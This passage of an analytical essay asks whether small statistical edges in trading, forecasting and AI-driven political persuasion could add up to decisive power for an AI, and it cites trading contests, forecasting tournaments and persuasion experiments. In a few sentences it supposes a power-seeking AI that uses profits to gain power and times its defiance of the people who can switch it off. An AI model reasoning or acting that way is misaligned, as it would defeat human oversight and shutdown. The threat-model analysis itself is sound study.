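IR, the information ratio, is an investor's annual return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and the outcomes, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect foresight. N is the number of independent forecasts in a year. IC equals 2p − 1 for even-money bets that the investor gets right with probability p, and the law then reduces to the formula for the 51% coin.

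Someone who forecasts once a quarter whether the stock market will rise needs an IC of 0.5, or to be right 75% of the time, to achieve an information ratio of 1, which most professionals would envy. With 10,000 forecasts a year, being right 50.5% of the time is enough to achieve the same ratio.

The law assumes that the forecasts are independent. By the formula for correlated decisions in the baseball section, Medallion could not get the equivalent of 19,000 independent bets, however many it made, if the average correlation between its bets were above about 0.00005. The law also assumes that skill stays the same as the number of forecasts grows. In practice people make their best forecasts first, so average skill falls as they add more. If quadrupling the number of forecasts halves the average skill, the ratio doesn't change.

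Grinold also assumed that investors can act on every forecast, in the right amount and at no cost. In 2002, Roger Clarke, Harindra de Silva and Steven Thorley relaxed part of this assumption by multiplying the right-hand side by a "transfer coefficient", the correlation between the positions an investor would like to hold and those the fund's rules permit. If it is 0.5, half the value of the forecasts is lost.

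The law concerns the steadiness of profits and doesn't measure their size. If Virtu's daily results were independent, its daily ratio of 3.1 would correspond to an annual ratio of about 49, more than twenty times Medallion's. Yet Virtu's trading income in 2013, after exchange fees and similar costs, was $414.5 million, while Medallion would make $6.6 billion in an average year on $10 billion of capital.

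### How orders move prices

Neither firm could grow simply by placing larger orders, because a large order pushes the price against whoever places it. Researchers have found much the same pattern in many markets. The cost, as a fraction of the price, is roughly

σ × √(Q/V),

where σ is the standard deviation of the price over a day, Q is the size of the order and V is the total amount traded that day.

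Suppose a trader expects a share to rise by 0.1%, and that each day its price typically moves by 2% and $100 million of it changes hands. The table counts only the cost of buying, not the cost of selling.

| Order | Cost of moving the price | Left of the 0.1% edge | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 0.08% | $8 |
| $111,000 | 0.067% | 0.033% | $37 |
| $250,000 | 0.1% | 0 | $0 |
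| $1 million | 0.2% | −0.1% | −$1,000 |

The trader makes the most profit, $37, with an order of about $111,000. The edge's capacity is $250,000, a quarter of one percent of the day's trading, and any larger order loses money even though the forecast is just as good. If the edge doubled, the best order would be four times as large and the profit eight times as large. A trader with a large edge therefore gains far more than one with a small edge, which weakens an argument that relies on edges staying small.

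Renaissance has dealt with this limit by keeping Medallion at around $10 billion. It bought out the last outside investors in 2005. According to Financial Advisor, employees can still invest, but the firm limits how much based on their position, pay and ownership. The fund also seems to pay out large sums each year to stay the same size, according to the 7 Circles blog post *Renaissance*.

A $10 billion fund that reinvested everything at Medallion's compound rate of 63.3% would have $111 trillion after 19 years, more than all the world's listed shares were worth in 2022. A fund that stayed at $10 billion and paid out 66% a year would have distributed about $125 billion over the same period. Medallion pays out its profits like the second fund, which is why its owners' wealth is in the billions rather than the trillions.

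Renaissance also runs bigger funds for outsiders, with many of the same researchers, but it has not been able to reproduce Medallion's edge on that larger scale. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that the outside funds returned 21.5% and 10.7% in 2016, while Medallion returned 25% after higher fees in what was a relatively slow year for it. The gap was far wider in 2020, when Medallion gained 76% and Renaissance's main stock fund for outsiders lost about a fifth, according to press reports.

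### Signals that fade

Other traders can also find a signal and trade on it until it stops being profitable. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested this in 2016 with 97 patterns that academics had reported in share returns. An example is the tendency of shares that have done well over the past year to keep doing well for a while. For each pattern, they measured the return of a portfolio that traded on it. After the original study's data ended but before it was published, returns were 26% lower than in the study, and after publication they were 58% lower.

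Studies tend to report patterns whose returns were inflated by luck, which explains at most the first 26 percentage points of the later decline in those returns. McLean and Pontiff attributed the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the patterns and traded on them, which moved prices until less profit remained.

Newer estimates are less favorable. Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov studied 204 such patterns and also subtracted trading costs. They found that since the early 2000s, when electronic trading became cheap, the average pattern earned only a few hundredths of a percent a month after publication. Antoine Falck, Adam Rej and David Thesmar found that more recently published patterns lost a larger share of their risk-adjusted return after publication. Each later year of publication added about five percentage points to the loss.

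A secret signal should last longer than these public patterns, but rivals can discover it for themselves. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT studied a simple strategy that each day buys shares that did worse than the market the day before and bets against those that did better. The position in each share is −(r − m)/N, where r is the share's return the day before, m is the average return on all shares that day and N is the number of shares. The strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, which suggests that rivals had found the same signal. When edges fade like this, a trading firm's researchers must keep finding new signals just to maintain its profits.

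### August 2007

Khandani and Lo built their strategy to investigate the week of 6 August 2007. From 7 to 9 August, several hedge funds that traded on statistical patterns suffered some of their worst losses ever, although the stock market as a whole moved little. The simulated strategy lost 6.85% in those three days. With positions worth eight times its capital, which was not unusual for such funds, it would have lost about 27% and then gained almost 24% on Friday 10 August.

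Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Other funds had found the same signals and held the same shares, so its selling caused them losses too. Some of them then sold to reduce their risk, and prices moved further. The evidence is indirect, since Khandani and Lo couldn't see any fund's trades, but the sharp rebound on Friday fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

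Each fund had spread its money over hundreds or thousands of shares, which looked like separate bets but behaved like a single bet for three days. A fund that sold on Thursday evening missed the recovery, so its losses became permanent. This risk was greatest for funds that had borrowed more than they would have under the Kelly rule.

Even the most profitable trading firm can lose more on a few large positions than it makes on many small trades. Jane Street, a market maker based in New York, lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about ten years, according to Fortune's *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (2026). Much of the loss came from Asian shares and a stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies. A partner told staff that the firm's short-horizon trading seemed "more profitable than ever", but millions of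 small trades could not make up within the month for a few large positions that fell together.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Fast, automatic trading can also lose money faster than people can react. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest market makers in American shares, installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old program the firm had stopped using years before. The new software used a setting that had once switched on the old program, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old program and kept sending out orders.

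The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had been trying to fill 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. The staff then made things worse by removing the new software, which they suspected was at fault, from the seven servers where it was working. The old program started up on those as well.

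The loss was about 300 times what Virtu earned on an average day. Nothing suggests that Knight's ordinary trading had stopped being profitable. Knight survived only by selling most of itself to a group of investors that week. A rival took it over the next year, and Virtu bought the successor company in 2017. Virtu gives up some income to avoid this kind of ruin by freezing any strategy with unexpected results, even good ones.

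### Revenues in 2025 and 2026

Market makers have nevertheless become some of the most profitable companies in finance. Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul* gives the 2025 figures in the table.

| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 | Latest figures for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | more than $40 billion by mid-August |
| Hudson River Trading | about $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion in the second quarter |
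| Citadel Securities | about $12.2 billion | more than $15 billion in nine months |

The Hudson River Trading figure comes from Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*, which puts the firm's net profit for that quarter at $7.4 billion. The Citadel Securities figure comes from *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. Jane Street had 3,500 employees in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), so it took in about $11 million per employee.

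Jane Street's totals also include gains on long-term investments, which are not the product of small edges. Sen, reporting for Reuters, attributes part of its record first quarter in 2026 to the rising value of its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. Such a stake is a single large bet on the distant future, the opposite of what Virtu described.

Market makers also depend on other people's need to trade. Davies (2026), in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, explains that 2026 suited them because prices swung a lot without going far in either direction, and investors kept changing their minds. Funds that use mathematical models to predict prices had a poor year in the same market, although they hire the same kind of mathematicians and physicists. Trading between impatient buyers and sellers was evidently more profitable that year than skill in predicting prices.

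### Language models as traders

Levine (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Pick the Stocks*, distinguishes two ways to trade with AI. One is to train a model on past prices to predict future ones, which is roughly what quantitative hedge funds already do. The other is to ask a chatbot which shares will go up. Most public tests in 2025 and 2026 used the second method, and most of the models lost money.

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrencies, using only numerical data such as prices and volumes. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* notes that small changes to the instructions could alter the models' behaviour. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231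 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four had between $4,126 and $5,799. Together, the six models lost 30% of their starting money.

The winners may just have been lucky. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had both doubled their money a week before the end, but they then lost most of the gain. All six models made a profit on only 25% to 30% of their trades, so the share of winning trades didn't distinguish winners from losers. Fees mattered more. Qwen3 Max paid $1,654 in fees, over two-fifths of what it would have made without them. Nof1 found that in early runs the models traded too often for tiny gains, which fees then wiped out, as the rake can in poker.

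A later round used American technology shares. Eight models each received $10,000 at the start of each of four two-week contests. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that they lost about a third of the total and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Thirty-two fair coin tosses would produce six or fewer heads about once in 3,700 attempts, but the models traded similar shares in the same weeks, so their results contain much less information than 32 independent tosses. The best result came from Grok 4.20, which made 158 trades in a contest where Qwen made 1,418.

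HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a longer test on live currency markets, in which ten models each started with $100,000 in April 2026. It is unclear whether the money was real. After six weeks, results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, although one part of the announcement has Kimi with the best return. Models that traded more or took more risk did not generally do better.

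Such contests are too short to identify a good trader. A fund with Medallion's ratio of 2.1 would lose money in about a third of two-week periods. The consistent losses are more informative than the rankings, because frequent trading and high fees will make almost anyone lose money. The models also lacked a professional firm's private data and cheap, fast connections to exchanges. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

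On narrower tasks, language models did better. ThinkAdvisor reports that in a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Share prices already reflect much of the same information, which reduces what would otherwise be a very large trading edge. The trading firm Optiver gave language models the exam it gives its interns, and its *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes the models as surprisingly good at the basics.

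Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, calls the public results so far "indistinguishable from random" in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*. But he expects anyone whose AI finds a lasting edge to keep quiet, since trading on it pays better than talking about it. Public contests are therefore weak evidence of what trading firms' own systems can do. Hudson River Trading's head of AI expects the firm's computing capacity to increase dramatically in 2027, and the firm presumably has private results that justify the expense.

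### Why none of them controls the markets

Renaissance has had an edge for more than three decades, but no trading firm has used such an edge to gain control of a market, let alone a state. Proponents of the small-edges argument can reply that the firms never tried. Their owners wanted money, and once they had enough they gave it away, bought houses or retired, whereas an AI that wanted power would use its profits to seek it.

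Some of the owners did want political influence, however. Gregory Zuckerman recounts that in 2016 Simons gave vast sums to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign while Mercer, who had made his money from the same fund, financed Donald Trump's. Fortune's *Conservative Megadonor Robert Mercer Is Stepping Down As CEO* (2017) reported that in November 2017 Mercer gave up his post as joint chief executive and sold his stake in the news site Breitbart. His trading profits gave him more influence over an election than most people have, but far from control over it.

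The firms' motives can't explain the limits on their profits. Renaissance would have had to cap the size of its Medallion fund even if Simons had wanted to rule the world, because larger orders would have moved prices just as much.

The other reply, that every firm faced equally skilled rivals, is more convincing. Non-bank trading firms took in $114 billion in 2025 and banks $260.7 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge*. Jane Street took about a tenth of the combined total. Its competitors recruit from the same universities and buy the same computers, so no firm can stay far ahead. An AI with no equal could take a much larger share, but it would have a large edge over everyone, and the argument was supposed to work with a small one.

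All of that revenue, about $375 billion, is only around 5% of what the US federal government spends in a year. An investor who could foresee which companies would succeed might earn far more than this by owning them, but that requires the long horizon that small edges were meant to make unnecessary. A trader who took all the revenue would also change the market, since investors who always lose to the same opponent have reason to trade less or somewhere else.

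Governments can also intervene long before a firm becomes dominant. FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* says that rivals and regulators tend to see private information, or enough capital to move prices, as an unfair advantage, so such advantages rarely last. In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating share indices, barred it from the country's markets and impounded about $567 million of its profits. Jane Street denied the accusation but had to deposit the money before the regulator let it trade again.

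## Forecasting: an edge on world events

The sceptics in the first section expect intelligence to help least with predicting politics and society. Since 2024, AI systems have competed against people on forecasting questions such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran. These events are noisy, but each question eventually has a known answer, so researchers can measure the edge.

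### Scoring a probability

Forecasters answer with probabilities, and the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens, and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

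If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. For an event with a 60% chance, a perfect forecaster averages a score of 0.24, and one who says 50% averages 0.25. An error of ten percentage points worsens the average score by only 0.01.

One question is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose an event has an even chance, and one forecaster says 50% while another says 60%. The first has an edge of 0.01, but the noise in the difference between their scores is 0.1, ten times as large. The better forecaster needs about 400 such questions to have a 98% chance of being ahead. If the second forecaster says 55% instead, the noise is 20 times the edge, about the same ratio as for a good batter, and the better forecaster needs 1,600 questions for the same chance.

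### Superforecasters and AI systems

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the term. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions come from time series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and often concern one-off events.

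The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that a model tested in October 2025 still trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points. By July 2026, several systems had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of them, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and then combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

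The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. Only 57 of their market questions have outcomes so far. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected to the frozen human baseline. It also complained in *Not So Fast* that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are too much like dataset questions.

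The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 of them. Scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question the bots would score −20 if, for example, they gave the actual outcome a probability of about 41% and the professionals gave it 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added the latest season's results on 1 December.

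| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Bots' forecast where professionals gave the outcome 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The gap almost vanished between mid-2025 and spring 2026. But with 99 questions, the margin of error for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a small edge. Individual professionals did better than individual bots, taking six of the top ten places in summer, including the first four, and nine of the top ten in spring.

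The bots look a little better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that they held five of the top ten places in the summer cup in late August. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the competing companies, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Together, these results put the AI edge over the best human forecasters close to zero. That fits a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. They think that luck accounts for most of the remaining error in forecasting geopolitical events and that trained people are already near the limit, so (f − p)² in the formula above is already small for them. The results also fit a steady improvement in AI forecasting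 that happens to be passing the human level in 2026. Another year or two of scores should be enough to tell which explanation is right.

Even if AI forecasters are no more accurate than humans, they can produce far more forecasts. The same article describes a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. But adding forecasts does not help if they share the same errors. In the summer 2026 tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

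### Beating the crowd

To profit from its forecasts, an AI would have to beat the market price, not just individual people. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36%.

ForecastBench participants see a recent price or crowd forecast for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tests whether their own forecasts improve on it. Of 527 entries with enough results, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, each beating the market by about 0.02 Brier points. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored barely better than guessing when they weren't given the price. Seeing it improved their scores greatly, but they would still have done better to copy it.

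Averaging many models' forecasts doesn't solve the problem. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that an average of language models had about twice the market's Brier score, even after allowing for traders' ability to keep updating. Earlier research found that such averages matched a human crowd, but the people in that crowd each made one forecast without seeing the others', whereas traders learn from one another's bets.

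### Accuracy at a distance

In the long project behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected experts' forecasts, mostly for one to five years ahead. Accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast, and specialists were hardly better than well-informed people from other fields. A few questions had longer horizons, and the last of the 25-year forecasts could first be scored in 2022.

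*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analysed forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The average Brier score worsened by about 0.002 on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders for each extra year ahead.

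Some of that decline occurs because more events have time to happen over a longer period, not because forecasters lose skill. On nuclear weapons, the event in question had happened in one case in 42 within five years and in five in 42 within 25. Somebody who knew only those frequencies would have scored 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat this standard by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. They also beat non-specialists, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists.

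So some knowledge stays useful for decades, but only on some subjects. The study is small, and Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance. The results also depend on there having been no nuclear war. Proliferation specialists had put the chance of one within ten years at 5% on average, against 13% from the others, so they scored better. If war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73.

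No AI system has a comparable record, since the ones that match superforecasters are less than two years old. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the few resolved so far are mostly short-range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also treats long-range accuracy as an open question.

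Over shorter periods, AI's lead over the market seems to be larger when the outcome is further away. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Several of the best models were more accurate than the market price when the outcome was far off, but in the final hours prices became more accurate than any model because traders reacted faster to news. Three-quarters of the events were sports, so this is weak evidence about politics.

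Market prices may also be easier to beat on distant events. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), market prices had a Brier score of 0.032 in the last 30 days before settlement and 0.107 more than 180 days before. Distant events are harder to predict, but traders also have less reason to correct a price if their money will be locked up for years. The effect of locking up money may be small. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a long horizon made prices less accurate by only 0.72 percentage points, about a tenth of the theoretical prediction.

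AI's lead probably can't keep growing as forecasts reach further ahead, though. Everyone can see an event coming when it is about to happen, and if it is so far off that today's evidence has no bearing on it, nobody can do better than state how often such events happen. A better forecaster can have an edge only between those two points. Nobody has measured where AI's lead would peak.

Errors in long-range forecasts may also be correlated. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A hundred bets on such forecasts would mostly have won or lost together, almost as if they were a single bet.

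### Profits on prediction markets

The most impressive profit on record is self-reported. A founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which means doubling the money about every two weeks.

A small edge could produce that growth. If the AI made 300 independent even-money bets a week, one after another, and staked the share of its wealth that the Kelly rule recommends, it would need to win only about 52.5% of them, before fees. But the recommended stake is 5% of wealth, or $100,000 per bet once the AI has $2 million. Alexander writes that a bettor can typically put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced market before the price corrects. At $3,000 a bet, the same edge earns an average of $150 per bet, or about $45,000 a week, however rich the bettor is.

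The gains would therefore stop compounding at about the size the founder reached. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again and end up with $200 billion, the founder said no. His AI had already taken the easy money, and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

A simple model shows how competitors using similar forecasts reduce the profit. If every bettor follows the Kelly rule, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each has. Suppose an AI correctly gives an event a 60% chance and everyone else says 50%. As more bettors adopt the AI's forecast, the price rises toward 60%, which leaves less profit on each bet.

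| Share of money that follows the AI's forecast | Market price | Average growth in wealth per bet for those who follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50 cents | 2.0% |
| 10% | 51 cents | 1.6% |
| 50% | 55 cents | 0.5% |
| 90% | 59 cents | 0.02% |

When half the money follows the forecast, three-quarters of the growth is gone. The bets also reveal most of the forecast, which anyone can now read from the price for free. As with the trading signals in the previous section, the edge shrinks as people use it. How fast this happens on real prediction markets is unclear, and one founder's remark about new competitors doesn't establish the rate.

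Trading costs can remove a small edge even sooner. Yang and colleagues simulated betting $1 on whichever side of each contract was better value according to GPT-5's forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's. The bets returned an average of 94 cents. A forecaster can therefore match the market's accuracy and still lose money, although this is a harsh test, since a sensible trader would skip contracts where the forecast was very close to the price.

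### From forecasts to decisions

Outside betting, a forecast is worth something only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a port authority can spend $1 million to prepare for a strike that would otherwise cost it $10 million. It should prepare if the chance of a strike is above 10%. An AI that corrects the authority's estimate from 30% to 40% makes it much more accurate, but the authority would prepare either way. A smaller correction, from 12% to 8%, leads the authority not to prepare. That saves $1 million and exposes it to an expected loss of $800,000 (8% of $10 million), so the correction is worth $200,000.

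The authority would probably rather know whether a pay rise would prevent the strike. That takes a conditional forecast, a prediction of what would happen if somebody took a certain action. AI is less proven at these. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

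Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about cause. If strikes are more common in years when the port offers a pay rise, that may be because managers offer one only when workers are already angry. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to separate cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real port.

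Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to learn from. If the authority raises pay and no strike follows, it can't tell whether the warning was correct. The union may notice the preparations and pick another date. A port that faces one serious strike threat a year would need 400 years to collect enough results to detect a ten-point edge, so the authority has to trust the AI's record on other questions, which may not apply to strikes.

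### Short forecasts, often renewed

Planners can often manage without long forecasts if they keep updating short ones and adjusting to them, as in feedback control. In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen worked out when this works. In their model, a decision maker tries to keep up with a changing environment, as a farmer might choose crops to suit a changing climate. Both a poor match and a change of course reduce the payoff. They found that short-range predictability can matter much more than long-range predictability, even when changing course reduces the payoff sharply, the decision maker gives the future heavy weight and the long run is very uncertain.

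A standard version of such a model shows why. Let x be the decision maker's position and θ the ideal one. The cost in each period is

(x − θ)² + a(x − previous x)²,

where a sets the price of moving. The decision maker should look ahead, but give each further period less weight by a constant factor λ. If future costs count as much as present ones, λ is the solution below 1 of

λ + 1/λ = 2 + 1/a.

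The table gives the weight of a forecast relative to information about the present.

| Cost of moving (a) | 1 period ahead | 5 periods ahead | 10 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| 10 | 73% | 21% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 37% |

When changing a decision costs little, a forecast for ten periods ahead is almost worthless, because the decision maker will have plenty of time to adjust. Even when changing it costs ten times as much, that forecast gets only 4% of the weight. This supports the argument that small edges can add up to a decisive advantage, since the evidence of AI forecasting skill is strongest at short range.

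Long forecasts become valuable again as changing course gets harder. In the bottom row, conditions ten periods ahead still count more than a third as much as current conditions. Some decisions can't be reversed at all. An AI seeking power could manage its money or its suppliers with short forecasts, but it would need a longer one to decide when to defy the people who can switch it off.

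## Elections: small shifts in opinion

A campaign can change the result of an election with a very small shift in opinion, because the leading candidate usually takes the whole office, however narrow the lead. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. A casino with a lead that small would have earned almost nothing. Unlike a chess player, an elected government can also change the rules before the next contest.

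### Campaigning without AI

Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. In a typical experiment, a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters, and researchers later compare those voters' choices with the choices of similar voters the campaign did not contact.

In the earlier experiments, contacting voters in the last two months before a general election moved support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a margin of error of −0.29 to 0.55. That is about one vote for every 800 people contacted, and the true effect could easily be zero. With the new experiments included, phone calls and face-to-face conversations had an average effect of 0.58 points, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

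Contact worked better when voters had no party label to go by, moving votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman think that by the end of a general election campaign, most voters have already heard the arguments and party loyalty decides their vote. Replies from the other side can't explain the missing effect, because opponents didn't know which voters were in the experiment and so couldn't target them.

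### Persuasion by AI

In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for a presidential candidate. More than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that supported one of them, and rated it again. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the average shift was a couple of points, and some of it remained a month later. The chatbots had larger effects on about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The largest shift came among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, which fits Kalla and Broockman's findings on contests without party labels.

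A companion study in *Science* covered policies instead of candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the best model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. For one model, GPT-4o, about 36–42% of the effect remained after a month.

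Neither study compared AI with human campaigners. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants. In one of them, some people watched a campaign video while others talked to a chatbot. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by 20.3 points, and the video by 13.5. Both figures come from questions asked immediately afterwards.

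*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against the toughest human opponents so far. In 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI competed against members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

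Most of this edge seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across all groups, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate.

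### How much of the effect lasts

Persuasion by both people and machines fades. The table compares effects measured soon after contact with those measured later in the same or similar voters.

| Contact | Soon afterwards, in points | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertising for Rick Perry, governor of Texas | 5.4 | about 0 within a week |
| Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race | about 6 | about 0 by election day |
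| Chatbot on college fees for immigrants | about 13 | about 5 after five weeks |
| AI on British political issues | 12.9 | 1.9 after 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders on the same issues | 7.3 | 0.4 after 5 to 10 months |

The first two rows come from Kalla and Broockman and are the only ones about real candidates in a real campaign. The last two come from the contest with the debaters and canvassers. By the follow-up in that contest, the AI's edge over people had shrunk to 1.5 points. A campaign could try to keep the effect from fading by waiting until the last week, but voters are hardest to persuade then.

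AI may be more useful for getting supporters to vote than for changing minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so experiments on opinion may be a poor guide to what people do. The effect on turnout may be smaller, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a polling station.

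### From a conversation to a share of the vote

A rough estimate of what a campaign gains needs three numbers:

change in vote share = effect per conversation × share of voters who have one × share of the effect that lasts.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, provide all three. A conversation moved opinion on college fees by about 13 points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks, or 38%. To find out how many people would talk to a chatbot outside a survey, the researchers ran advertisements on Meta's social networks offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, which is 0.88%. The result is

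13 × 0.0088 × 0.38 = 0.044 points,

or 44 votes per 100,000 adults. If the campaign reached 130 million Americans, that would be about 57,000 votes.

The next table changes one number at a time. The reaches of 10% and 50% and the 38% in the last row are assumptions. Every row also assumes that people who change their minds about a policy change their votes to match, which is generous. The last column assumes an otherwise tied race in which unforeseeable swings have a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly the error of a late poll.

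| Case | Effect per conversation | Voters reached | Effect that lasts | Change in vote share | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured values | 13 points | 0.88% | 38% | 0.044 points | 50.6% |
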